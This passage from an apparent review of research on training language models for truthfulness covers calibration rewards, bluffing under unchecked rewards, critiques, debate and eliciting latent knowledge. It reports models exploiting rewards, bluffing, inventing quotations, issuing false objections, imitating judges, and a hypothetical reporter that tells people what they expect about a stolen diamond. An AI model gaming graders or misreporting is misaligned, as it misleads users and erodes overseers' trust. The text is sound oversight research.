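Rewarding correct answers made one model clearly less faithful, barely changed another's faithfulness and made the third more faithful. The third model's accuracy fell even though the training rewarded accuracy, so that run may have gone badly. On the news questions, its answers became more faithful during training while its reasoning became less faithful.

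Unfaithful reasoning behind a right answer can cause mistakes elsewhere. The researchers took such cases and had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on the unsupported sentences. One of the models gave unfaithful answers to 59% of the new questions, and another to 49%. These rates are higher than typical because the researchers kept only the question that produced the most errors out of five written for each case.

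The models also learned to exploit the sentence-by-sentence reward. They wrote sentences that the passage supported but that added nothing to the reasoning, and each one earned a reward. The researchers had to add a penalty for repeating earlier sentences.

For *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran two small Qwen3 models on 2,500 problems, had a much larger model find the first false step in each failed solution, and then asked the small model about that fact on its own. In nearly 70% of the cases with a hallucination, it answered the separate question correctly. Their training method gives more of the reward to steps that agree with the model's other attempts at the same problem, so it needs no outside source of facts. The gains were modest. For one model, the score on a hallucination test rose from 51.1% with ordinary GRPO to 52.4%, while an older step-by-step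 method reached 54.3%. Comparing attempts can expose occasional errors, but not those the model makes every time.

### Three-valued rewards and stated confidence

The most direct remedy is to put the penalty into the reward. *TruthRL* (Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives separate rewards for correct answers, false answers and expressions of uncertainty. If these are 1, −1 and 0, the threshold for answering is 50%. In the example with eight attempts, one right guess, five wrong ones and two admissions would average −0.5. An admission would score half a point above the average and a wrong guess half a point below it, so training would favour admitting ignorance over guessing wrongly. Nie and colleagues report that *TruthRL* reduced factual hallucinations, but note that such methods score only the final answer, not the reasoning.

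*R-Tuning* relabels training examples with "I don't know", which requires the developer to find out in advance what the model knows. A three-valued reward needs only a checker, and it adapts as the model's knowledge changes during training. But it sets the same confidence threshold for all users. A model trained with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers will learn to answer when it is 60% sure, which may be acceptable for quiz questions but too risky for questions about medication.

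Another approach is to have the model state its confidence and reward it for stating it accurately. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) calls its version RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and the reward is

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which statisticians have long used to grade weather forecasts. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

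p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero when *q* equals *p* and lowers the reward otherwise, so the best policy is to state the true probability. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. For an answer that is right 60% of the time, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.20.

The reward for correctness matters as much as the Brier score. With the Brier score alone, a model could earn a perfect score by giving answers it was sure were wrong and stating 0% confidence. Kalai and colleagues make the same objection to using calibration as a measure of hallucination. With both parts, a model that honestly states its chance p of being right earns p² on average, so answers more likely to be right earn more.

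An invented example shows how the rewards differ. Suppose a well-calibrated model faces 300 questions. It has a 90% chance of being right on 100 of them, a 60% chance on another 100 and a 20% chance on the rest. If training teaches it to respond perfectly to each reward, the expected results are:

| Reward | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 170 | 130 | 0 |
| Penalty of 1 | 150 | 50 | 100 |
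| Penalty of 3 | 90 | 10 | 200 |
| Stated confidence | 170 | 130 | 0 |

The stated-confidence reward produces as many false answers as right-or-wrong scoring, because even an unlikely guess receives a small reward. But each answer is labeled 90%, 60% or 20%. A user who ignores every answer below 75% gets the results in the third row, and one who sets the cutoff at 50% gets those in the second. This is more flexible than a fixed penalty, but only for people who act on the labels. Most graders and users respond to tone, so a firm sentence followed by "confidence: 20%" may still mislead them.

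Training on correctness alone can damage calibration on tasks unlike those in training, a finding that Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) credit in *HARPO* to the RLCR researchers. This is a reason to reward accurate stated confidence even when the model seems to be doing well on the checked tasks.

### Checking long answers automatically

A biography or a medical explanation contains many claims, which can't all be checked against a single reference answer. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues had a model write several versions of an answer, scored each automatically for accuracy, and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring versions. Compared with the chat version of Llama 2, their model's factual error rate was 58% lower in biographies and 40% lower in answers to medical questions.

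Researchers have since tried to reward the parts of an answer separately. RLFH, a 2025 method described in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, splits a reply into single statements, judges each one, and bases the rewards on those judgments. The model being trained does the judging, so a falsehood that it consistently judges to be true will pass. LoVeC, also from 2025, extends the idea behind RLCR by having the model attach a confidence score to every sentence of a long answer.

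*HARPO* uses a separate judge, a model with 4 billion parameters trained to mark the passages of an answer that a supplied source doesn't support. During training, other models lost points in proportion to the share of unsupported text in their answers. An answer could earn a further reward for good writing only if the judge marked no passages. Qwen3-4B's rate of hallucinated answers on a question-answering test fell from 3.29% to 1.02%, and its creative writing score rose from 17.0% to 27.5%.

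The same judge measured the hallucination rates and supplied the reward, so the measured fall could partly reflect errors that the judge misses. Yu and colleagues had tested the judge against human labels, and it caught 65% of the question-answering replies that contained a hallucination and 61% of the summaries that did. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 answers contain a hallucination and the judge catches 65 of them. If training removed those 65 and left the others alone, the measured rate would fall to zero while 35 hallucinations remained. That would still be a large improvement. It would be smaller if the model also learned to make more of the errors that the judge misses, and the judge's figures couldn't show this.

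Training made the judge's flags more accurate, but it also made the judge miss more hallucinations. Across all the human-labelled tests, the untrained version caught 81% of the answers with hallucinations, but only 61% of the answers it flagged contained any. After training, it caught 72%, and 86% of its flags were right. The trained judge was better by the usual measure that combines the two rates. When used to assign rewards, it is less likely to penalize a true answer but more likely to reward a false one.

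### Paying for claims that nobody can check

Many training setups reward one kind of answer without verifying it. For example, when a model judges whether a program is correct, ordinary tests can prove that the program has a bug, by finding an input on which it fails, but they can't prove that it has none. A reward for answering "correct" whenever the tests find no bug therefore also rewards that answer for every faulty program whose bugs the tests miss.

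Bottman and Oblomkov studied when this teaches a model to bluff. They gave two small models Python functions, half of them correct and half with a single change that made them fail. A model could call a function correct and receive a reward *b* without any check. Or it could call the function buggy and supply an input to expose the bug, which earned *r* if the input worked and nothing if it didn't. Calling a faulty function correct is a bluff, and in this set-up it always earns *b*.

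Let *p* be the share of the model's attempts to expose a bug that succeed. In a GRPO group of *n* answers about a faulty function, of which *k* are bluffs, the average reward is [kb + (n − k)pr] ÷ n. A bluff differs from that average by

b − average = (n − k)(b − pr) ÷ n

This is positive when b is greater than pr, and then training makes bluffing more common. Honesty should survive when

pr ÷ b > 1

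For the first model, *p* was 0.735. If both verdicts earned the same reward, the ratio would be 0.735 and the model should learn to bluff. To prevent this, the reward for a proven bug has to be at least 1.36 times the reward for an unchecked "correct".

The guessing threshold is a special case. Add *c* to every score in the earlier rule, so that abstaining scores *c*, a right answer 1 + *c* and a wrong one 0. Abstaining now earns the reward that needs no check, and *pr/b* > 1 becomes *p*(1 + *c*) > *c*, the same inequality as before. A ratio below 1 then makes a model decline questions it could answer. The researchers tested this on school mathematics problems with a model that solved 70% of them. With a penalty of about 3, which gives a ratio of 0.94, the model kept answering. With a penalty of about 9, it ended up declining almost everything in both runs. The rule for a single question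 would have had it answer whenever it was more than 90% sure, but training on a shared penalty taught it to abstain in general.

Most of the experiments used small logic puzzles, in which the model had to decide whether a conclusion followed from some facts and rules. Across seven combinations of model and task, no run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, defined as giving the honest verdict at most 20% of the time. Runs with a ratio well below 1 generally collapsed, while the outcome just below 1 depended on whether the model improved in time. With a ratio of 0.95 on the easier puzzles, bluffing spread at first and honesty fell to between 6% and 48%. But the model also got better at the attempts that the checker rewarded. Its success rate rose from 77% to about 86%, which pushed the ratio for the current model above 1, and all four runs recovered. The race in the paper's title is between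 bluffs crowding out honest attempts and honest attempts becoming more successful.

To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, at the checker's initial average rate, so getting better at the task no longer increased the reward. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed, while five of the runs with a checker survived and two ended in between.

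Increasing the reward for the honest verdict stops helping at some point. A model that learns to report bugs in faulty programs also becomes more likely to report them in correct ones, because training shifts the verdict on both. At a ratio of 2, the two code models still called about 79% and 78% of correct programs correct, much as before training. At a ratio of 3, they called only 45% and 52% of them correct, although they caught around 90% of the faulty ones. The researchers had predicted that this problem would start at a ratio of about 2.2.

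The safe range for code may be narrow, because the same influence also works in the other direction. Early in training, the model learns from the correct programs to say "correct", and it then says this about faulty ones too. With a ratio of 1.25, the code models' honesty fell nearly to zero and was still recovering when training ended. According to the calculation, honesty rises from the start only if the ratio is above about 2.1, which is almost as high as the ratio at which too much reward begins to do harm.

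A developer can avoid part of this problem by changing the rewards during training. On the harder puzzles, the honesty rate of a model trained from the start at a ratio of 0.92 fell to between 4% and 15% and never rose above 47%. When the researchers first rewarded the same model only for verdicts with a valid proof, then switched to the lower rewards, its honesty rate stayed at or above 67% in all three runs.

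The paper defines honesty as the share of cases in which the model gives the true verdict even though it earns no reward, so it measures truthfulness. To test whether the collapsed models still represented the truth, the researchers used a simple classifier fitted to the model's internal activity before training. Given one puzzle of each kind, the classifier still ranked them correctly at least 92% of the time, which suggests that the models had learned to misreport the distinction and had not lost it. However, the internal signal had also shifted, and with its original cut-off the classifier gave the false verdict on more than half of the relevant puzzles.

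The models had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters, and the runs lasted at most 200 steps. Many of the results near the threshold come from a single run, and for code the researchers could only narrow the threshold to between 0.95 and 2. The threshold also depends on the algorithm, because standard GRPO divides the rewards by their spread within each group. On the easier puzzles, this would move the threshold to the point where both verdicts receive the same reward. For a large model and open questions, the ratio is more useful as a warning about which behavior a reward encourages than as an exact setting.

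### Where checkers run out

In the logic puzzles, the model could prove either verdict, so training could reward only valid proofs. Throughout, between 90% and 99.5% of the verdicts from models trained this way were honest. This isn't practical for code or for much of what people ask chatbots. In the example of the lawyer, a model that says a court has ruled on protective gear can cite a real case, which a database can confirm. If the model says that no court has ruled on the matter, a database search that finds nothing is weak support. Rewarding the negative answer without checking it would teach the model to give it whenever a case was hard to find, but never rewarding it would teach the model to keep citing something.

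Other claims have no checker, such as which of two treatments suits a patient better or why a company failed. Developers can leave such claims out of the reward, treat them as true or treat them as false. Suppose a reply makes ten claims, each with a 10% chance of being false, and the checker can assess six of them. If training removes every error the checker can detect and leaves the other claims as they were, the reply will still contain 0.4 errors on average, down from one. It will nevertheless get a perfect score if the reward leaves out unchecked claims or treats them as true. Treating them as true also lets the model raise its score by replacing claims that might fail a check with claims that nobody can test. Treating unchecked claims as false removes that incentive, but teaches the model to drop true statements for which the checker has no source.

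## Helping graders with sources, critiques and debate

If no checker can settle a claim, someone has to judge it, and developers have tried to make that easier. A model can cite sources for its claims, a second model can point out faults in the answer, or two models can argue in front of a judge. The grader then has less to work out alone but has to decide how far to trust the help.

### Sources and quotations

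In *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web through a text-only browser. The model first learned to imitate people using the same browser. It copied useful passages as it read and cited them in its answer. A reward model trained on human comparisons then picked the best of up to 64 attempts. Graders preferred these answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time.

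With the citations, the graders' task was to judge whether the cited passages supported the claims, which is much quicker than researching an unfamiliar subject. But OpenAI's researchers warned that a more capable model might pick sources that graders would find convincing, even if those sources misrepresented the evidence as a whole.

DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) attached a word-for-word quotation to each answer. Graders found the answer plausible and supported for 80% of questions in a set people had typed into Google, and for 67% in a set that asked for longer explanations. When the model declined to answer the third of questions it was least confident about, the rates for the rest rose to 90% and 80%. But on TruthfulQA, it could support false answers with genuine quotations. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan.

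A source can be wrong, out of date or meant as a joke, or its claim can be narrower than the answer's. A model can also quote the one study that found an effect and leave out the ten that did not, and a grader who checks only the quotation will miss the omission. In the HalluHard test, newer models with web search often failed even the easier requirement that the cited source support the claim.

Models can also describe how they checked an answer, and these descriptions can mislead a grader in an unexpected direction. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models judge restaurant recommendations that were either right or broke exactly one of the user's requirements. The models also saw customer reviews, always including one that exposed the error. The researchers varied whether each review was labeled with its restaurant's name. They also varied the account of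 how the recommendation had been checked, from none to a detailed one that falsely claimed to have verified the broken requirement.

The AI graders rejected at least 99% of the wrong recommendations whatever the account said, but the longer accounts made some graders reject more correct recommendations. The most affected grader's false alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%, while the rates for two Claude models barely changed. Many false alarms occurred because the reviews didn't show which restaurant they described, and adding the names sharply reduced the number of false alarms. The result is reassuring only for errors that graders can detect from the evidence they have. It doesn't show what would happen if the model being graded claimed to have checked something the grader couldn't see.

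### AI-written critiques

A critique shows the grader where to look. Saunders and colleagues trained models to point out flaws in summaries and gave these critiques to labelers, who then found about 50% more flaws. The labelers also found the flaws planted in deliberately misleading summaries about 50% more often.

Labelers took most of the flaws they reported directly from the model's critiques. The researchers also found signs that the models could recognise a flawed answer without being able to say what was wrong with it, which leaves the grader with nothing to check. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but there was no clear trend towards closing the gap between recognising flaws and explaining them.

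In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model to critique code. To get errors whose location they knew, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and explain each one. They also asked the contractors to make sure that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI used the ratings to train a reward model, and used that model to train a critic called CriticGPT. The method is ordinary RLHF, except that the graders already knew of one bug that a good critique should find.

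In one example, a user wanted a function to open files only inside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's code tested whether the file's full path started with that name. CriticGPT's critique was that someone could get around the test with a similarly named directory. Files in "/safedir-old", for instance, would pass. The code looks reasonable and works on ordinary inputs, so a reviewer could easily approve it.

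CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the human reviews being shorter, and then to gaps in the reviewers' knowledge of particular Python libraries and the difficulty of some bugs.

Graders preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with errors that ChatGPT had made itself. An earlier rater had already noticed these errors, so the figure is weak evidence about plausible errors, and the results on planted bugs are more relevant. CriticGPT also identified hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that graders had rated "flawless", although most of that data did not involve code.

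CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. The researchers could adjust how much it wrote by having it choose, from 28 samples, the critique with the highest value of

reward model's score + weight × number of passages criticised

A larger weight produced longer critiques, which tended to cover more real problems but also contained more invented ones and quibbles. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique deleted some of its comments. These teams of contractor and critic caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones.

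A critic's false reports matter more as the model it checks improves. Suppose a critic reports a fault in 80% of wrong answers and in 20% of correct ones. If half of 1,000 answers are wrong, it makes 400 justified reports and 100 false ones. If only 100 are wrong, it makes 80 justified reports and 180 false ones. A grader who trusts every report will then reject more correct answers than wrong ones.

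### Debate about a hidden text

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two AI systems by having them argue for opposing answers and rewarding the one a judge picks as the winner. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. In the invented example of the court case, one debater might cite *Harlan v. Westbrook Foods*, and the other would reply that no such case appears on the cited page of the law reports, which the judge could check by looking up that one page.

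Their first experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image, and the debaters took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The judge's accuracy was 89% when the debaters chose the pixels, up from 59% when they were chosen at random.

Later experiments used short stories instead of images. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this work, describes the design. The debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, and the judge, who has not, must choose between two answers. The debaters can show the judge passages that the system certifies as genuine. In the baseline, called consultancy, other judges hear from a single consultant, who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. Consultancy stands in for ordinary RLHF, where a grader sees one persuasive answer and no reply to it.

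In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people served as the debaters, consultants and judges. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters and reported 88% accuracy for human judges and 76% for AI judges, compared with 60% and 48% without help. Judges' accuracy rose when the debaters were more persuasive but fell when the consultants were.

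Two features of the design favoured debate. First, the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, which made it less reliable than one that could choose a side, so consultancy was a weak baseline. Second, the debaters had information the judge lacked. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage, which suggests that part of the gain came from showing the judge relevant text. A developer could get that part of the gain by giving graders better access to sources.

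### When the judge can see everything

In many tasks, a grader can read all of the material, such as a program or proof, but may not be able to follow it. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), by Kenton and others, tested debate on such tasks in mathematics, programming and logic, with weaker models as judges. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these tasks than on those where information was hidden from the judge, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer unaided.

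Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps under these conditions. A stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. In debate, a critic decided whether to agree and then presented its own case. In consultancy, the judge heard only the proposer, which was never assigned an answer to defend. The researchers knew which verdicts were right because they tested the programs by running them and compared the logic answers with a hidden solution.

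They scored judges by macro-F1. For the verdict "correct", and again for the verdict "incorrect", the F1 score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For each of the two verdicts a judge can give, precision is the share of those verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of answers deserving that verdict that receive it. F1 combines precision and recall into one score. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the two verdicts, so a judge can't do well by always giving the same one.

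| Task | Debater (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Change in macro-F1 with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 points |

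The changes in the second and third rows are small enough to be due to chance. With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points, so its size also depends on how the instructions are worded.

Where debate helped, it mainly made judges less likely to accept wrong answers. Their false positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while they rejected about as many correct answers as before. Reducing false positives is more useful for training than reducing wrongful rejections, because accepting a wrong answer rewards the model for an error, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

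In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's claims as something to verify. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge. The judge also checked far less after seeing the critic's claims, and tended to summarise the disagreement instead of resolving it. Because no pairing had only a better critic or only a judge that verified claims, the experiment can't show whether either would have been enough alone.

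A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. The method therefore takes much less work, and the results support independent criticism more directly than back-and-forth debate.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the explanation has already changed. In June 2026, the same researchers added mathematics problems and rewrote their online account of the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?* The new version attributes the difference to whether the judge is above a certain level of ability. That level can't be a simple solve rate, since debate helped Gemini 3 Flash, which solved only 13% of its logic tasks, but not gpt-oss-20B, which solved 59% of its programming tasks. The two sets of tasks also differ in difficulty, so the solve rates are hard to compare.

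### Debate with human judges

In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* on debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific and technical developments. One topic was supersonic passenger flight. Someone who believes that it never existed will probably also believe that US policy in the 1970s only supported exploratory research, when the policy restricted an existing market. The researchers recorded what people believed beforehand and balanced the groups so that about half started with the right general belief.

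The 507 participants were divided among five versions of the experiment. In the main debate version, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In the consultancy version, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The contrast is less certain than it looks. The debate percentages match 38 correct answers from 92 people before the discussion and 53 after it. The margin of error on 57.6% is about ten points, so the judges may have done little better than guessing. They also started below 50%, so changing their answers at random would have moved them towards 50%. After the discussion, the debate group was nine points more accurate than the consultancy group, but the margin of error on that difference is about 15 points.

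Combining the verdicts of several people helped more. When judges were grouped and their votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy. Across the debate and deliberation versions combined, 61.3% of all judgements were correct, compared with 75.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, which were 28% of the total. A developer could therefore train only on the confident verdicts, provided the model does not learn to make judges confident in wrong answers.

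Debate did much less for AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which may have been chance. Three other commercial models barely changed or improved too little to rule out chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The commercial models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so they had less room to improve than the people did. These results matter for training because only AI judges can practically evaluate millions of debates.

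### Training models to debate

Most of these experiments used models that were already trained, but the original proposal was to train models through debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained models to argue about stories the judge could not read. Judges became more accurate, which an earlier attempt had not clearly achieved. But the debaters still had the advantage of having read the stories.

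Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained models on competition mathematics, with nothing hidden. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which works like RLHF but with an AI judge. A single Gemini 2.5 Flash model learned two roles. As "Alice", it solved a problem, and as "Bob", it criticised her solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If a share *r* of the votes went to Alice, the rewards were

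Alice: r        Bob: 1 − r

The judge never changed. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results. For comparison, they trained one version without Bob and another with a checker in place of the judge.

Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell, the usual pattern of over-optimisation. She learned to add remarks that imitated the judge or an opponent, and about 90% of her solutions contained them when training was 30% complete. With a critic, such remarks did not appear late in training, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and Alice stayed near her best level.

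Her best accuracy also improved, though not by much. It was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% with the checker, so debate closed 45% of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

Slower training may explain part of the delay in over-optimisation. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, to keep the contest stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. The version without a critic therefore changed more at each step. A comparison at equal learning rates would show how much of the benefit comes from debate.

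The critic, Bob, also exploited the judge. In early trials, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, until the researchers limited them to between 50 and 150 words. One set of instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but he got more reward by objecting, and late in training he rarely conceded. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply then raised her accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge, although she also learned to use capital letters and accusations.

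A related test shows why a critic's knowledge may not reach the judge. The researchers trained Bob with the right answers, and he learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When they instead rewarded him for persuading the judge of the truth, he improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too erratic for Bob to learn from.

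In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), which Kenton and colleagues describe, training with debate also raised accuracy on mathematics problems, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with false objections, and this got worse over time. Kenton and colleagues note that the starting model in that experiment could already solve most of the problems, and that its reasoning was kept short to make them harder. Both studies found that a critic trained to win will exploit a weak judge unless something restrains it, but they differ on whether debate with a restrained critic still makes the judge more reliable. Both also used mathematics problems, which have clear right answers.

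### Deference and confirmation bias

In most debate experiments, the judge does not know which answer the model would give on its own. Real graders usually do, and they may assume it is right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied this with people who knew the model was usually but not always right.

In the first study, 192 people answered difficult questions with two possible answers and could talk to GPT-4. On its own, GPT-4 got 75% of such questions right. Half of the people first read the model's arguments for both answers, which made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. In the second study, people researched the model's longer answers online, and some also received research advice from the model. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones.

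Simple arithmetic shows why deference is hard to beat. A person who always accepts a model with accuracy *a* will be right a share *a* of the time. Suppose another person rejects a share *d* of its wrong answers and a share *f* of its right ones. With two possible answers, that person is right more often only if (1 − a)d is greater than af, or

d ÷ f > a ÷ (1 − a)

To judge answers more accurately than someone who accepts them all, a person grading a model that is right 75% of the time must be more than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. At 95% accuracy, they must be more than 19 times as likely. As the model improves, a grader whose judgement stays the same will eventually be less accurate than someone who accepts everything. But accepting everything provides no information for training.

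Recchia and colleagues also re-examined the 2022 experiment by Bowman and others, in which people working with a model did better than the people or the model alone. On factual questions, people who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. The original gains may have come partly from people who answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy works only while people know things that the model does not.

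A debater can also exploit judges' biases. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to make them longer, fill them with jargon, add logical fallacies or repeat early impressions of the case. The rewritten side sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes accused an innocent suspect.

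The changes moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study was too small to confirm the effect of any single technique. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so ordinary padding or jargon would probably have less effect. However, training would select for effective techniques in much the same way. Even an advantage this small could matter, because RLHF can turn a slight preference among graders into a large change in a model's answers.

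### Arguments too long to check

Debate assumes that an honest opponent can find the false step in a dishonest argument. But an argument can be so long or complicated that neither debater can find the false step, even if the opponent has good reason to think the conclusion is false. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. The judge sees one debater with a detailed case and another who can only say that something must be wrong with it.

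Suppose an argument's conclusion depends on all 200 of its steps, and each step seems 99.5% likely to be true. An objection to any particular step would almost certainly fail. But if the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the argument as a whole is weak.

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and others proposed in 2025, the prover divides a claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives each a probability of being true. The estimator doesn't have to identify the false step, because accurate probabilities are enough to show that the conclusion is doubtful. The prover can challenge an estimate, and the debate then continues on that smaller claim. The theory behind the method requires, among other things, that the conclusion not depend on tiny changes in the estimates.

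Practical evidence is scarce. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou describe the first complete test of the method, in which they trained language-model agents to reason about long texts. They matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions as closely as they could, but still report that the incentives were misaligned.

Another way to reduce the judge's work is to have the models settle most of the dispute themselves. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two models with different answers look for the point on which their disagreement depends. After each exchange, each model can keep its answer or adopt the other's. The judge then checks either a shared answer or one narrow question. On expert-level exam questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with ordinary debate, in which neither model could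 change sides.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow their instructions and reason reliably. Judges will usually accept an answer that both models support, even if it is false, whereas in ordinary debate one model would always object. The gain therefore shows how honest models can make their reasoning easier to judge, but we can infer little from it about models rewarded for persuasion during training.

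### Errors that judges share

A debater trained against one judge can learn that judge's weaknesses. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) show in theory how judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and suggest that diverse juries might reduce the risk. This depends on the jurors making different mistakes, as it does when graders vote on an answer.

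AI judges often make the same mistakes as one another. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models on judging whether answers were correct. The best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. Choosing judges with different weaknesses might help, but a developer would have to know which cases each of them gets wrong. Having the judges debate did not help either, as even the best group was less accurate than its strongest member alone.

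Experiments by Carro and colleagues suggest why discussion can do harm. They instructed AI judges to start with either a true or a false belief about the topic, then let them deliberate. In panels of three copies of the same model, a lone judge with the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. In panels of three different models, lone judges abandoned right answers 18.7% of the time and corrected wrong ones 25.8% of the time. The differences in these three-judge panels could be due to chance, but panels of seven showed the same reversal more clearly. Discussion raised the accuracy of the mixed-model panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%.

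The same concern applies to critics. In all five pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested, the debater and the judge came from the same developer, so they may have learned some of the same mistakes. A critic from another developer might notice different errors.

### As the gap in ability grows

More capable models write more convincing errors, but they are also better critics, so the help they give graders could in principle keep pace with the errors. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were generally better at criticising their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticise. They did not test whether a person of fixed ability can keep using the critiques as the subjects become harder.

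The evidence on weaker judges is less encouraging. When Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before it voted and limited it to short verdicts, Alice learned to exploit it faster. Adding Bob's critique and Alice's reply slowed the judge's loss of accuracy during training but did not stop it.

Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how the gap in ability between an overseer and the system it oversees affects oversight in four games, including debate and a game in which the overseer looks for hidden flaws in code. They rated players on a chess-style scale, where a 400-point lead gives the stronger player about a 10 in 11 chance of winning. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, oversight succeeded most often in debate at any given gap, but in every game it became less likely to succeed as the overseen system grew stronger.

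Engels and colleagues also considered nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees one that is stronger still. The smaller gap in capability makes each step more likely to succeed, but more steps create more opportunities for failure. If each step independently succeeds 90% of the time, a five-step chain succeeds only 59% of the time.

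## What models learn when the grader is wrong

Critiques, sources and debate can make graders more accurate, but they will still accept some wrong answers. A model trained on their verdicts might learn to give true answers or to give whatever answers graders believe. Both strategies would score well as long as graders are usually right.

### Reporting the truth or predicting the grader

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault, where an AI operates the many devices that protect a diamond. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a faked picture. To predict that picture correctly,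 the AI must somehow represent that the camera no longer shows the room, but people can't tell this from the video.

The owners therefore want to ask the AI whether the diamond is still there. They add a reporter, which answers questions using the AI's internal computations, and train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator puts into words what the AI represents about the diamond. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

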